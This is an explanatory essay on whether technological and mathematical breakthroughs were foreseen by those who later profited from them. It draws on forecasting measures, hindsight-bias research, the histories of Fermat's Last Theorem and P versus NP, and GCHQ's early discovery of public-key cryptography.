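# Whether past technological breakthroughs, including mathematical ones, were anticipated by the people who later profited from them

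## What it means to have anticipated a breakthrough

A technological breakthrough is a single technical or mathematical advance that makes possible something that was previously impossible or unaffordable. Examples include the aeroplane and the number theory behind modern encryption. The beneficiaries of a breakthrough are the people, firms and states that later profit from it in money or power. Whether they anticipated it depends a good deal on how anticipation is defined. In the strict sense, anticipation is a belief held before the event about whether, when or how an advance would come, what it would be useful for, or who would gain. It also requires a dated record from before the event, such as a letter, patent, paper, trade or forecast.

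The question is somewhat urgent because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. If past advances usually surprised experts and beneficiaries, expert doubt about transformative AI is only weak evidence that it is far off. The doubt is stronger evidence if those people usually had warning. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that surprise is the usual case. He wrote that key technologies have very often still looked decades away five years before they arrived, even to scientists close to the work.

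### Five things to foresee, five groups to ask

A person can be right that an advance is possible and still be wrong about when it will come, which technical route will work, how people will use the result, and who will end up richer or stronger because of it.

The origins of Microsoft's operating system show that foreseeing a technology's use is different from foreseeing that the technology is possible. According to *Managerial Foresight and Attempted Rent Appropriation* (Ahuja, Coff and Lee, 2005), Bill Gates knew in 1981 that IBM wanted an operating system for its new personal computer, and he bought one called 86-DOS from a firm named Seattle Computer for $50,000. Seattle Computer already owned the system but didn't foresee this use for it, as the low price shows. Gates needed no technical foresight because he knew of a customer. Governments have also misjudged what a technology would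 change, even after paying to develop it. After the Second World War, many American leaders expected the atomic bomb to remove the need for much conventional warfare. Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* says this assumption did the armed forces serious harm in the first hot conflict of the Cold War.

It matters just as much whose expectations are at issue. Beneficiaries may come from any of five groups: originators, who find the theorem or build the device; other experts, who work in the same field but did not make the advance; incumbents, the firms or bodies already established in the field that the advance changes; investors; and governments. Pairing each group with each of the five objects of foresight gives twenty-five questions, and some kind of record could help answer each one.

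| | That it is possible | When it will come | By what route | What use it will have | Who will gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Originators** | Notebook, patent application | Letter or work plan with a target date | Design drawings, sketch of a proof | Uses listed in a patent | Terms of a licence, founding of a firm |
| **Other experts** | Paper or referee's report for or against | Survey answer with a year | Research proposal | Lecture or article on applications | Move to a particular firm |
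| **Incumbents** | Internal technical memorandum | Product schedule | Research budget by method | Market study | Managers' trades in the firm's shares |
| **Investors** | Money committed before a working device | Bet or option with an expiry date | Stake in one method over its rival | Investment memorandum | Shareholdings and prices |
| **Governments** | Report of an expert committee | Procurement timetable | Contract for one design | Military requirement, secrecy order | Export control, industrial plan |

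Claims that "nobody saw it coming" or that "the insiders knew" usually rest on one or two of these cells. A physicist can write in a letter that a device is feasible without predicting when it will be built, and an investor can make a shrewd bet on the eventual winner without understanding at all how the technology works.

### Surprise in bits

If a forecaster stated a probability, we can measure how surprising the outcome was rather than only label the forecaster "caught out" or "vindicated". If the forecaster gave an event probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂(*p*) bits if it happens and −log₂(1 − *p*) bits if it doesn't. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, and each halving of the outcome's probability adds another bit.

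| Forecast | Surprise if it happens | Surprise if it does not | Average, if the forecast is well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If one forecaster gave an advance a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, its arrival is 3.32 bits less surprising to the first, which favours the first by odds of ten to one. An event given a probability of exactly zero is infinitely surprising if it happens, and people do make such forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students later judged that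 a tenth of the outcomes they had given no chance had happened.

The surprise in bits depends on the period the forecast covers. Someone who gives an advance a 2% chance each year gives it about an 18% chance over ten years. If it arrives next year, the surprise is 5.6 bits on the one-year forecast and 2.5 bits on the ten-year forecast, though both express the same opinion. Quotations from famous sceptics seldom include a probability and often don't include a period, so any figure in bits for them is partly the historian's guess.

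A large surprise does not prove that a forecaster made a mistake, either. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game, so that last roll carries 4.3 bits of surprise even for a player who has reasoned perfectly throughout. An expert who said an advance was decades away just before it arrived may also have reasoned well and been unlucky, and only a series of forecasts can distinguish this from bad judgement.

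### Grades of evidence

Dated private actions, such as patent applications, share purchases and budget changes, are the best evidence of what people expected. People who act in private stand to lose money if they are wrong and have no audience to impress. Dated public forecasts are weaker evidence, because the speaker may be raising money or guarding a reputation. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sports fan who announces that the home team will win but backs down when offered a bet. Later recollections are the weakest evidence, because of distortions that psychologists have measured.

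Ahuja and colleagues show how private action can be evidence of anticipation. They matched 1,269 listed firms to patents the firms had applied for between 1988 and 1990, and identified each firm's strongest patent, chiefly by how often later patents cited it. They then looked at how much the firm's own managers had spent on its shares in three one-year windows, the earliest of which ran from eighteen to six months before the patent application. They found that managers bought stock well before their firms filed for breakthrough patents. Public sources would have revealed almost none of this, so a historian working from newspapers might have concluded that nobody expected the breakthroughs. In 68% of cases no public account of the patent ever appeared, and in only 6% of cases was there one before the patent office granted the patent.

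That study set a low bar, however. It counted any patent among the most cited tenth of its technical subfield as a "breakthrough", so the term covered advances far smaller than the nuclear reactor, and a manager with private knowledge of good research needed to look only a year or two ahead. Other investors do seem to treat such trades as informative. *Insider trading as a vehicle to appropriate rent from R&D* (Coff and Lee, 2003) examined more than 134,000 insider-trading events and found that share prices rose more after insiders' purchases at research-intensive firms. Selling can be evidence too. *Yesterday's enemy is today's friend* (Cha, Chan and Kim, 2025) studies what managers do after a competitor's innovation, and treats sales as a sign that the managers fear displacement and the absence of sales as a sign that they expect to build on the new idea themselves.

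Private action seldom implies that a person thought success highly probable. Someone who pays $1 for a stake that returns $200 if an invention works needs to think success only a little more likely than 1 in 200. In general, the buyer must think the probability is higher than the cost divided by the payoff, and for a cheap patent on a potentially enormous market that minimum is close to zero. An early patent therefore shows that its owner thought the advance possible, and perhaps little more. For measuring surprise, a public forecast with a number attached can be more useful, even if it is less sincere.

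### Hindsight bias

Recollection ranks last because of hindsight bias, the tendency to remember an event as having been more predictable than it was. The classic experiment is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked for the probability of each of four outcomes. Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Those who had read one extra sentence, reporting that the British won, put it at 57.2%. This difference is equivalent to a drop in the surprise of a British victory from about 1.6 bits to 0.8.

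Fischhoff found the same shift in groups he had falsely told that something else had happened, so the second group's shift can't be explained simply by their having learned something from the true outcome. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won, for example, put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those told no outcome. Over four stories and 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its apparent probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the detail that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses scored 5.78 with students who thought the British had won and 4.11 with those who thought they had lost. The students were largely unaware of these effects, and overestimated what they would have known without the answer. Knowing the outcome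 can also change which clues seem important in inventors' memoirs and company histories.

Fischhoff and Beyth came closer to the position of a beneficiary looking back, because their students had to recall their own forecasts. After Nixon's trips, the students tried to reproduce the probabilities they had written down beforehand. About three-quarters of them generally remembered giving higher figures than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though with groups this small the difference is suggestive at most. According to the line the two psychologists fitted to their data, students who had given an event a 10% chance and later believed it had happened would typically remember having given it about 58%. Some points behind the line rest on five judgements or fewer, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Even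 so, the results show clearly enough that the past had held far more surprises for the students than they remembered.

Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. But Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) surveys related work that has found the bias in many settings, including the evaluation of patents. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so even an honest inventor who knows about it is an unreliable source on what he or she once expected.

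### The selection effect among winners

Documents from the time protect against bad memory but not against a selection effect, the distortion that arises when someone chooses cases for their outcome. Suppose 100 people each bet their savings on one of five technologies paying off in one of four decades, and choose both at random. Only one of the twenty combinations pays off, the third technology in the fourth decade. On average, five people choose it, fifteen back the right technology too early and run out of money, and eighty back a technology that never pays off.

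Suppose 100 people each bet at random on a technology and the decade it will arrive, with a 5% chance of winning. The chance that nobody wins is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so some of them will almost certainly win and look like visionaries. Each winner can produce a genuine contract, signed long in advance, that names the right technology and decade. Such contracts are the best grade of evidence, yet none of the winners had foresight. A biographer who interviews only the winners will find that all of them were right. If five of the 100 win, the success rate is 5%, as expected by chance, and if those five bet again on the same terms, the expected number of repeat winners is 0.25.

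Those who profited need to be compared with everyone who placed a bet. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. A trait is associated with a higher chance of success if it is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, so a researcher needs both a representative sample and the population rate. In the paper's example, four of five hand-picked successes have a trait, but only six of all seventeen successes do, and including the failures shows that the trait is associated with failure. Historians of technology often lack records of the failures, because people who lost everything on the right idea twenty years too soon rarely leave archives.

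One-sided examples can sway people who know the examples are one-sided. Lifchits and colleagues showed participants five start-ups that had reached billion-dollar valuations. They told some participants about a founder of each company who had graduated from college, and told others about a founder who had dropped out. Participants acknowledged that the examples were one-sided, but those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet real money on a new company with a dropout founder.

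Accurately predicting an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from three years of the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* summarises the result: the well-known experts whose big successes came from going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. This happens because people who habitually make extreme predictions make most of the extreme predictions that come true. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the limiting case, in which judges look only at catastrophes that occurred, so always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy.

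Measuring surprise in bits shows how poorly that strategy performs over time. Suppose an event happens in one year out of a hundred, and every year an alarmist gives it a 90% chance while a sober forecaster gives it 1%. In the year it happens, the alarmist's surprise is 0.15 bits and the sober forecaster's is 6.64, so the alarmist seems to have foreseen it. Over the whole century, however, the alarmist accumulates about 329 bits of surprise and the sober forecaster about 8.

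Collections of expert blunders have the opposite bias, since a sceptic's remark becomes famous only when the thing he dismissed gets built. In 2013, readers raised a similar objection to *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a plan to study historical cases in which people had predicted events ten or more years ahead and acted on the prediction. One compared lists of successful predictions to picking out ten coin flips that had come up heads and being impressed by the run. Another thought the ratio of successes to failures in such a list was almost meaningless, but that systematic differences between the two could still be interesting.

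## Whether experts see a mathematical result coming

Mathematics avoids part of the selection effect because mathematicians write down many of their questions before anyone can answer them. A conjecture, which is a statement proposed as true but not yet proved, usually has a date and stays open if every attempt to settle it fails, so a historian can count failures as well as successes. Few famous conjectures made anyone money, unlike the number theory behind encryption, but they show how well experts predict when only the mathematics is in doubt.

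### Why a proof can arrive without warning

Outsiders may see no progress toward a mathematical proof until the day it is complete, because an argument with nine sound steps and one unsound step proves nothing. Checking individual cases doesn't help much either. Fermat's Last Theorem is a claim about infinitely many exponents, and the mathematician John Conway remarked in the NOVA television documentary *The Proof* (1997) that someone who has dealt with a million of them still has infinitely many left. An engine, by contrast, still runs with half the power an aeroplane needs, so engineers can plot its improvement from year to year.

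Sometimes there is a public signal that a result may be coming. A mathematician may find a reduction, a proof that one statement follows from another, which moves an old problem into an area with better methods. Or someone may invent a tool that works on related problems. Fermat's Last Theorem had a very clear signal of this sort, but most specialists still didn't expect a proof.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

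Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. By the 1970s number theorists had largely abandoned the problem. Andrew Wiles had wanted to solve it since he was ten, but he put it aside as a research student at Cambridge. He told NOVA that the only available techniques were 130 years old and didn't seem to get to the root of the problem.

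The signal came from the study of elliptic curves, which are cubic equations such as *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*². For almost every prime *p*, one can count the solutions in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by *p*, then subtract the count from *p*. *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* (Darmon, 2007) works through this example, and the results for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 are −2, −1, 1 and −2. These are also the coefficients of *q*², *q*³, *q*⁵ and *q*⁷ in the expansion of a particular modular form, a highly symmetric function of complex numbers. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which grew out of problems that Yutaka Taniyama posed in 1955, holds that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form. Mathematicians call a curve that has such a match modular.

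In 1985 Gerhard Frey noticed that if *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* were a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *aᵖ*)(*x* + *bᵖ*) would seem to have no matching modular form. His argument was incomplete, but Jean-Pierre Serre stated precisely what was missing, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. After that, a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, even just for semistable curves such as Frey's, would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *From the Taniyama-Shimura Conjecture to Fermat's Last Theorem* (Ribet 1990) outlined the argument in a journal three years before Wiles announced his proof.

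Specialists had seven years' notice of a possible route. Most also believed the conjecture they needed, which by Ribet's account had been gaining acceptance since about 1970. But few thought anyone could prove it. John Coates, who had supervised Wiles at Cambridge, told NOVA he probably wouldn't have expected to see a proof in his lifetime. Ribet placed himself among the "vast majority" who thought the conjecture completely inaccessible, and he didn't try to prove it. Darmon writes that most people believed it "unbreachable" until the summer of 1993.

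All three statements date from after the proof, so they are the weakest grade of evidence. They are still more credible than most recollections, because hindsight bias would lead people to remember the proof as foreseeable, and these mathematicians remember the opposite. Ribet's behaviour also fits his account, since he had done as much as anyone to bring the proof within reach and then did not pursue it. However, the mathematicians may have overstated the problem's difficulty to compliment the colleague who solved it.

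The published record gave little reason for optimism. Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, notes that before his work mathematicians had established modularity for only finitely many *j*-invariants, the numbers they use to group closely related curves. There are infinitely many *j*-invariants, so progress measured as a share of the total was still zero.

Wiles started work in late summer 1986, as soon as he heard of Ribet's result, and kept it secret. Within several months he saw that he could begin from the prime 3, where a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already supplied the modular form he needed. The turning point came in the spring of 1991, when he found a test in commutative algebra that let him compare the objects attached to elliptic curves with those attached to modular forms. He could then show for the first time that infinitely many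 *j*-invariants were modular. He didn't publish this partial result, which might have changed other people's forecasts.

In January 1993 Wiles confided in a Princeton colleague, Nick Katz. To check the argument without attracting attention, he gave a graduate course with the vague title "Calculations on Elliptic Curves", and the students drifted away until Katz was the only listener. In May a sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur gave Wiles the idea for the last group of curves, and on 23 June he announced the proof at a conference in Cambridge. Most of the audience had heard only a few days of rumour. The number theorist Karl Rubin called the proof an amazing piece of work in an email he sent from the conference that morning with the subject "big news" (Interesting People mailing list, 1993).

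Katz's questions exposed a flaw that autumn. Wiles tried to repair it, working with his former student Richard Taylor from January 1994, but by the end of August an alternative approach had failed too. On 19 September, while trying to work out exactly why his method couldn't work, he saw how to rescue the proof with an idea he had abandoned in 1991. Three weeks earlier, even Wiles, who was better informed about the proof than anyone, hadn't known that the solution was close.

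Progress was much easier to follow once the new method was public. Darmon describes how Fred Diamond soon extended the result to curves that are semistable at 3 and 5, regardless of their behavior at other primes. By 1998 Brian Conrad, Diamond and Taylor had covered every curve whose conductor, a number that measures its complexity, is not divisible by 27. A specialist could see exactly which curves remained, and in 1999 Christophe Breuil joined the three in announcing a proof for those.

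Yitang Zhang's 2013 theorem on prime numbers surprised experts for a different reason. Wiles was a leading specialist who hid his work, but Zhang was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, and hardly anyone would have thought to ask what he was doing. He proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, the first finite bound of this kind. There had been a public signal here too, because in 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that a finite bound would follow from a modest improvement on known results about how evenly primes are spread among arithmetic progressions. Experts had tried and failed to find a suitable improvement. Progress again became measurable after the breakthrough, and within about a year other mathematicians had cut the bound from 70 million to 246.

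### How long conjectures stay open

Even if experts can't tell when a particular proof will come, it may be possible to predict how often proofs come in general. In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland tried this in *New Scientist*. They looked at how long 18 famous problems had been open before mathematicians solved them, and estimated a 50% chance that the P versus NP problem would be solved by 2024. Readers objected that the sample left out unsolved problems, which made solutions seem to come faster than they do.

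Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, widened the sample to 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which 60 were settled and 84 still open. In the simplest model that fitted the data, open conjectures are settled at a rate of 1% a year. The average wait is then 100 years, and half of a group of conjectures should be settled within about 69 years.

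The research group AI Impacts found a longer half-life using a similar list. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that accounts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the method takes the fraction of conjectures still open just before that age that stayed open past it, then multiplies these fractions together. A conjecture that has been open for 40 years therefore counts as open up to age 40, rather than being dropped or treated as solved. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely.

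The main weakness of both studies is that Wikipedia lists the conjectures people remember, and a question settled in three years seldom becomes famous. Hisano and Sornette suspected that many conjectures with waits of between a few years and a few decades were missing. Bergal adds that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would bias the estimate the other way. The number of new conjectures has also grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, so most of those listed are too recent to show long waits. Hisano and Sornette tried three other families of curves, which fitted about as well, and concluded that the data were too sparse and the conditions too changeable for a meaningful result, so the half-life is a rough figure.

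Even a rough figure is useful in the constant-hazard model, which assumes that an open conjecture is equally likely to fall in any year, regardless of its age. If the half-life is *h* years, the chance that it falls within *t* years is

P = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

A conjecture with a half-life of 100 years has a 6.7% chance of being resolved within ten years. For 20 such conjectures, resolved independently of one another, the chance that all remain open after ten years is 2^(−20 × 10/100), or 25%, so the chance that at least one is resolved is 75%.

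| Half-life | One given conjecture falls within 10 years | At least one of 20 falls within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 69 years (Hisano and Sornette) | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 years | 6.7% | 75% |
| 117 years (Bergal) | 5.8% | 69% |

With a 100-year half-life, a conjecture named in advance has about a 7% chance of being settled within a decade (3.9 bits of surprise), while the chance that at least one of twenty such conjectures is settled is about 75% (0.4 bits). A mathematician can therefore be surprised by every major proof of her career and still be right to expect several more.

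Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A new tool may make it possible to solve several problems at once, as Wiles's did. The expected number of results in the decade would still be about 1.3, but they would tend to come in clusters, so the chance of getting none would be higher than 25%. The rate may also be rising. Scientific American reports that language models have helped mathematicians solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half the problems in a set called First Proof.

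A conjecture's age may also affect how much longer it stays open. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) compares the constant-hazard model with an argument that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If someone comes across a conjecture at a random moment in the time it stays open, there is a 75% chance that the last quarter of that time has not yet begun. A conjecture that is *t* years old at that moment therefore has a 75% chance of staying open for at least *t*/3 more years. For conjectures older than about 87 years, this estimate is longer than the constant-hazard model's at Hisano and Sornette's rate.

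Fermat's Last Theorem was about 349 years old in 1986. The argument from age gives a 2.8% chance of a proof within the next ten years, and a constant hazard with a 100-year half-life gives 6.7%. Both figures are low because neither accounts for what Ribet had just proved. A reader of Lipton and Regan's post suggested a model in which the chance of a solution jumps when a new tool arrives and then fades. This seems closer to how mathematics works, but fitting such a model would require dated lists of both tools and conjectures.

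### What experts expect of P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971. Most theorists think the answer is no, which they write as P ≠ NP.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%, which looks too high for their own model. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, but by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. Under a constant hazard, those years don't affect the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve, which is about 11%, or 13% if the rate grows by 2% a year along with the number of mathematicians. The deadline passed without an accepted solution, an outcome that carries 0.8 bits of surprise under the published forecast and 0.2 under the 11% one.

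The computer scientist William Gasarch has published three polls of people in the field. Gasarch (2002) reported 100 responses, Gasarch (2012, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*) reported 152, and Gasarch (2019, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*) reported 124.

| Poll | Said P ≠ NP | Said P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who took a side | Expected an answer before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
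| 2002 | 61 | 9 | 87% | 62% |
| 2012 | 126 | 12 | 91% | 53% |
| 2019 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 66% |

Among people who took a side, the share for P ≠ NP hardly changed across the three polls. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on Lipton's blog, interprets the polls as showing growing confidence that P ≠ NP, from 61% of all respondents to 83% and then 88%. But in the first two polls people answered freely by email, and 22 of the 100 respondents in 2002 said they didn't know. The 2019 poll used an online tick-box form, and nobody gave that answer.

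In 2019 Gasarch also separated out the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem. Of these experts, 99% said P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the others. They agreed much less on timing, with 55% expecting an answer before 2100 and 45% after. Treating that split as a probability, which is a stretch, gives a half-life of about 70 years, almost the same as Hisano and Sornette's figure for conjectures in general. Knowing the problem well seems to have helped the experts little in predicting when it would be solved. One respondent, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in effect described the constant-hazard model: "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." Of the 79 people who answered the timing question in 2002, 17 wrongly predicted a date before 2020.

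People disagreed even more about what mathematics would settle the problem. Of the 93 who guessed in 2019, about 40 said only that the mathematics would be new or hard.

Gasarch thinks many theorists expect more warning of a proof that P ≠ NP than of a proof that P = NP. A clever algorithm could prove P = NP tomorrow, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP seems to need methods nobody has. He asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists waking them at 3 a.m. to say that someone had solved the problem, without saying which way. Only about 20% switched to P = NP, fewer than he expected. Several respondents explained that the three theorists he had named all believed P ≠ NP themselves, so the question may not have measured what he intended.

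### When most experts guessed wrong

Majorities are often right about how a problem will be resolved, and *Guess Which Way?* gives the four-colour theorem as an example. One exception comes from complexity theory, where researchers used to expect that a machine able to guess would need more memory to confirm that no path exists through a network than to confirm that one does. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that the two tasks need essentially the same amount. Their proofs were only a few pages long and used a simple counting argument, so technical difficulty does not explain the surprise. However, Gasarch's polls began much later, and the evidence for what most theorists expected in 1987 is largely recollection.

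The Hirsch conjecture is a less clear case. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that any two corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a solid with flat faces, are connected by a path of at most *n* − *d* edges, where *n* is the number of faces and *d* the number of dimensions. In 2010, Francisco Santos announced a counterexample with 86 faces in 43 dimensions. This was less of a surprise to some specialists, who had long suspected that the conjecture failed in high dimensions.

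Partial progress can change expert opinion before a problem is solved. László Babai found an algorithm that decides whether two networks have the same structure in only slightly more than polynomial time, the usual standard for a fast algorithm. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, 70% of the experts thought a polynomial algorithm exists, compared with 40% of the others. One respondent said this was probably the opinion he had changed most since the previous poll, because of Babai's work.

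### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

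Popper supported the second premise with a logical argument. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today, along with the grounds for it, would already have made that discovery. He extended this to all scientific predictors, arguing that no person or machine could work out its own future results before reaching them.

The point holds for the content of a discovery. Nobody in 1986 could have written down Wiles's proof without proving the theorem. But a forecaster may want to know other things, such as whether a statement is true, how often results of its kind arrive and what would follow from them. Theorists can judge that P ≠ NP without a proof, and Bergal's half-life describes how quickly conjectures are resolved, regardless of the methods used. In 1986, Ribet even proved one consequence of a theorem that had not yet been proved. The second premise is therefore too strong if "how knowledge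 will grow" includes its rate and effects. If it covers only content, the conclusion no longer follows, since a person may be able to predict much of history without knowing the content of future discoveries. Popper allowed that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions.

His argument applies more strongly to questions nobody has asked yet. A half-life for conjectures covers only the problems on the list. In 1980 the list included Fermat's Last Theorem and the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, but not the claim that one implied the other, because, as Wiles told NOVA, nobody then had any idea they were connected.

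## Number theory and the firms and agencies that came to depend on it

Number theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Fermat's Last Theorem, now helps protect online payments and state secrets. G. H. Hardy, a leading number theorist at Cambridge, did not expect such uses. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he wrote that "Real mathematics has no effects on war." By "real" he meant the deep work of people like Fermat and Euler, as opposed to school algebra or ballistics. He added that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely anyone would for many years.

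Hardy's general claim was already false when he made it. Polish mathematicians had used the theory of permutations against the German Enigma cipher since 1932, but they worked in secret, so he could hardly have known. His forecast about number theory held up much better, since the first known military application of number theory came 33 years later, in 1973. His forecast about relativity lasted only five years, until the atomic bomb, whose energy the theory explains. Popular accounts tend to drop the time limit. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, ends the quotation before the words "for many years" and concludes that the 1973 discovery proved Hardy wrong.

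### How a public key works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending riders across the country with padlocked briefcases. Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared secret. It works as if Bob handed out open padlocks and kept the only key, so that anyone could lock a box that only he could open.

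A mathematical padlock needs an operation that is easy to do and very hard to undo without private information. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, uses the multiplication of prime numbers. With numbers far too small to be safe, it works like this:

1. Bob picks two secret primes, *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, and multiplies them to get *n* = 55.
2. He works out (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 40 and picks *e* = 3, which has no factor in common with 40. He publishes *n* and *e*.
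3. He finds a number *d* for which *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 40. Since 3 × 27 = 81, he can use *d* = 27, which he keeps secret.
4. Alice wants to send the number 2. She computes 2³ = 8, takes the remainder after division by 55, which is still 8, and sends it.
5. Bob computes 8²⁷ and takes the remainder after division by 55. He gets 2, Alice's message.

Step 5 works because 8²⁷ = 2⁸¹ = (2⁴⁰)² × 2. A theorem that Euler proved in the eighteenth century, extending one of Fermat's, implies that 2⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 55, so 8²⁷ leaves a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper knows 55, 3 and 8, but to find 27 in the same way she needs 40, which requires factoring 55 into 5 and 11. This is easy for 55, but nobody has published a way to factor the 617-digit numbers in common use on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

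### The same discoveries, twice

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found all of this several years before anyone published it.

| Date | Inside GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | James Ellis shows that encryption without a shared secret is possible in principle | |
| November 1973 | Clifford Cocks finds a practical method, essentially RSA | |
| January 1974 | Malcolm Williamson finds a different method | |
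| Autumn 1974 | Williamson finds a simpler version, which he writes up in August 1976 | |
| June 1976 | | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman present the idea without a working method |
| November 1976 | | Diffie and Hellman publish what is essentially Williamson's simpler version |
| April 1977 | | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman describe RSA |
| December 1997 | GCHQ discloses its work | |

Ellis began with a problem of cost, since the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication was obviously impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind when he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only that person could do. The receiver could take part in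 the encryption, so no shared secret was necessary.

Ellis then proved that a digital version was logically possible, using three enormous public look-up tables. The receiver looks up a random number *k* in the first table and sends the result, *x*. The sender looks up *x* and the message in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*. The receiver then looks up *z* and *k* in the third table to find the message. If the entries are in random order, an eavesdropper who doesn't know *k* has to search an entire column. For messages and keys of 100 bits, the second table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, so nobody could ever build it.

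*The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) is an unusually good dated record because it treats whether a practical method existed separately from when one would be found. Ellis saw no apparent reason to think such a method impossible and felt that one probably existed, but he did not think a solution was "at all imminent". One arrived in under four years. He also called one use, setting the keys of distant machines, very profitable.

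Cocks (2008) writes in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection to the idea in principle but couldn't think of a way to implement it, and that several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Cocks had just come from research in number theory, where multiplying primes is a natural example of something easy to do and hard to undo. He had been at GCHQ for about six weeks when his mentor described the problem to him, and he told Singh that the solution took him no more than half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had tried and failed.

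As with many proofs, little progress was visible before the answer came. Williamson found the result so implausible that he spent five hours at home, against the rules, looking for a flaw. Instead of finding one, he came up with his own method. In the simpler version of that method, two people agree on a public number *x* and a finite system of arithmetic. One picks a secret *a* and sends *xᵃ*, the other picks a secret *b* and sends *xᵇ*, and both can then compute *xᵃᵇ* to use as a key.

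Ellis already had the answer but misjudged when others would find it. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history article from America's National Security Agency (NSA), describes a classified paper that Ellis wrote in July 1976, a month before Diffie and Hellman had a working method. In it, he judged that they had little idea how to turn their concept into one.

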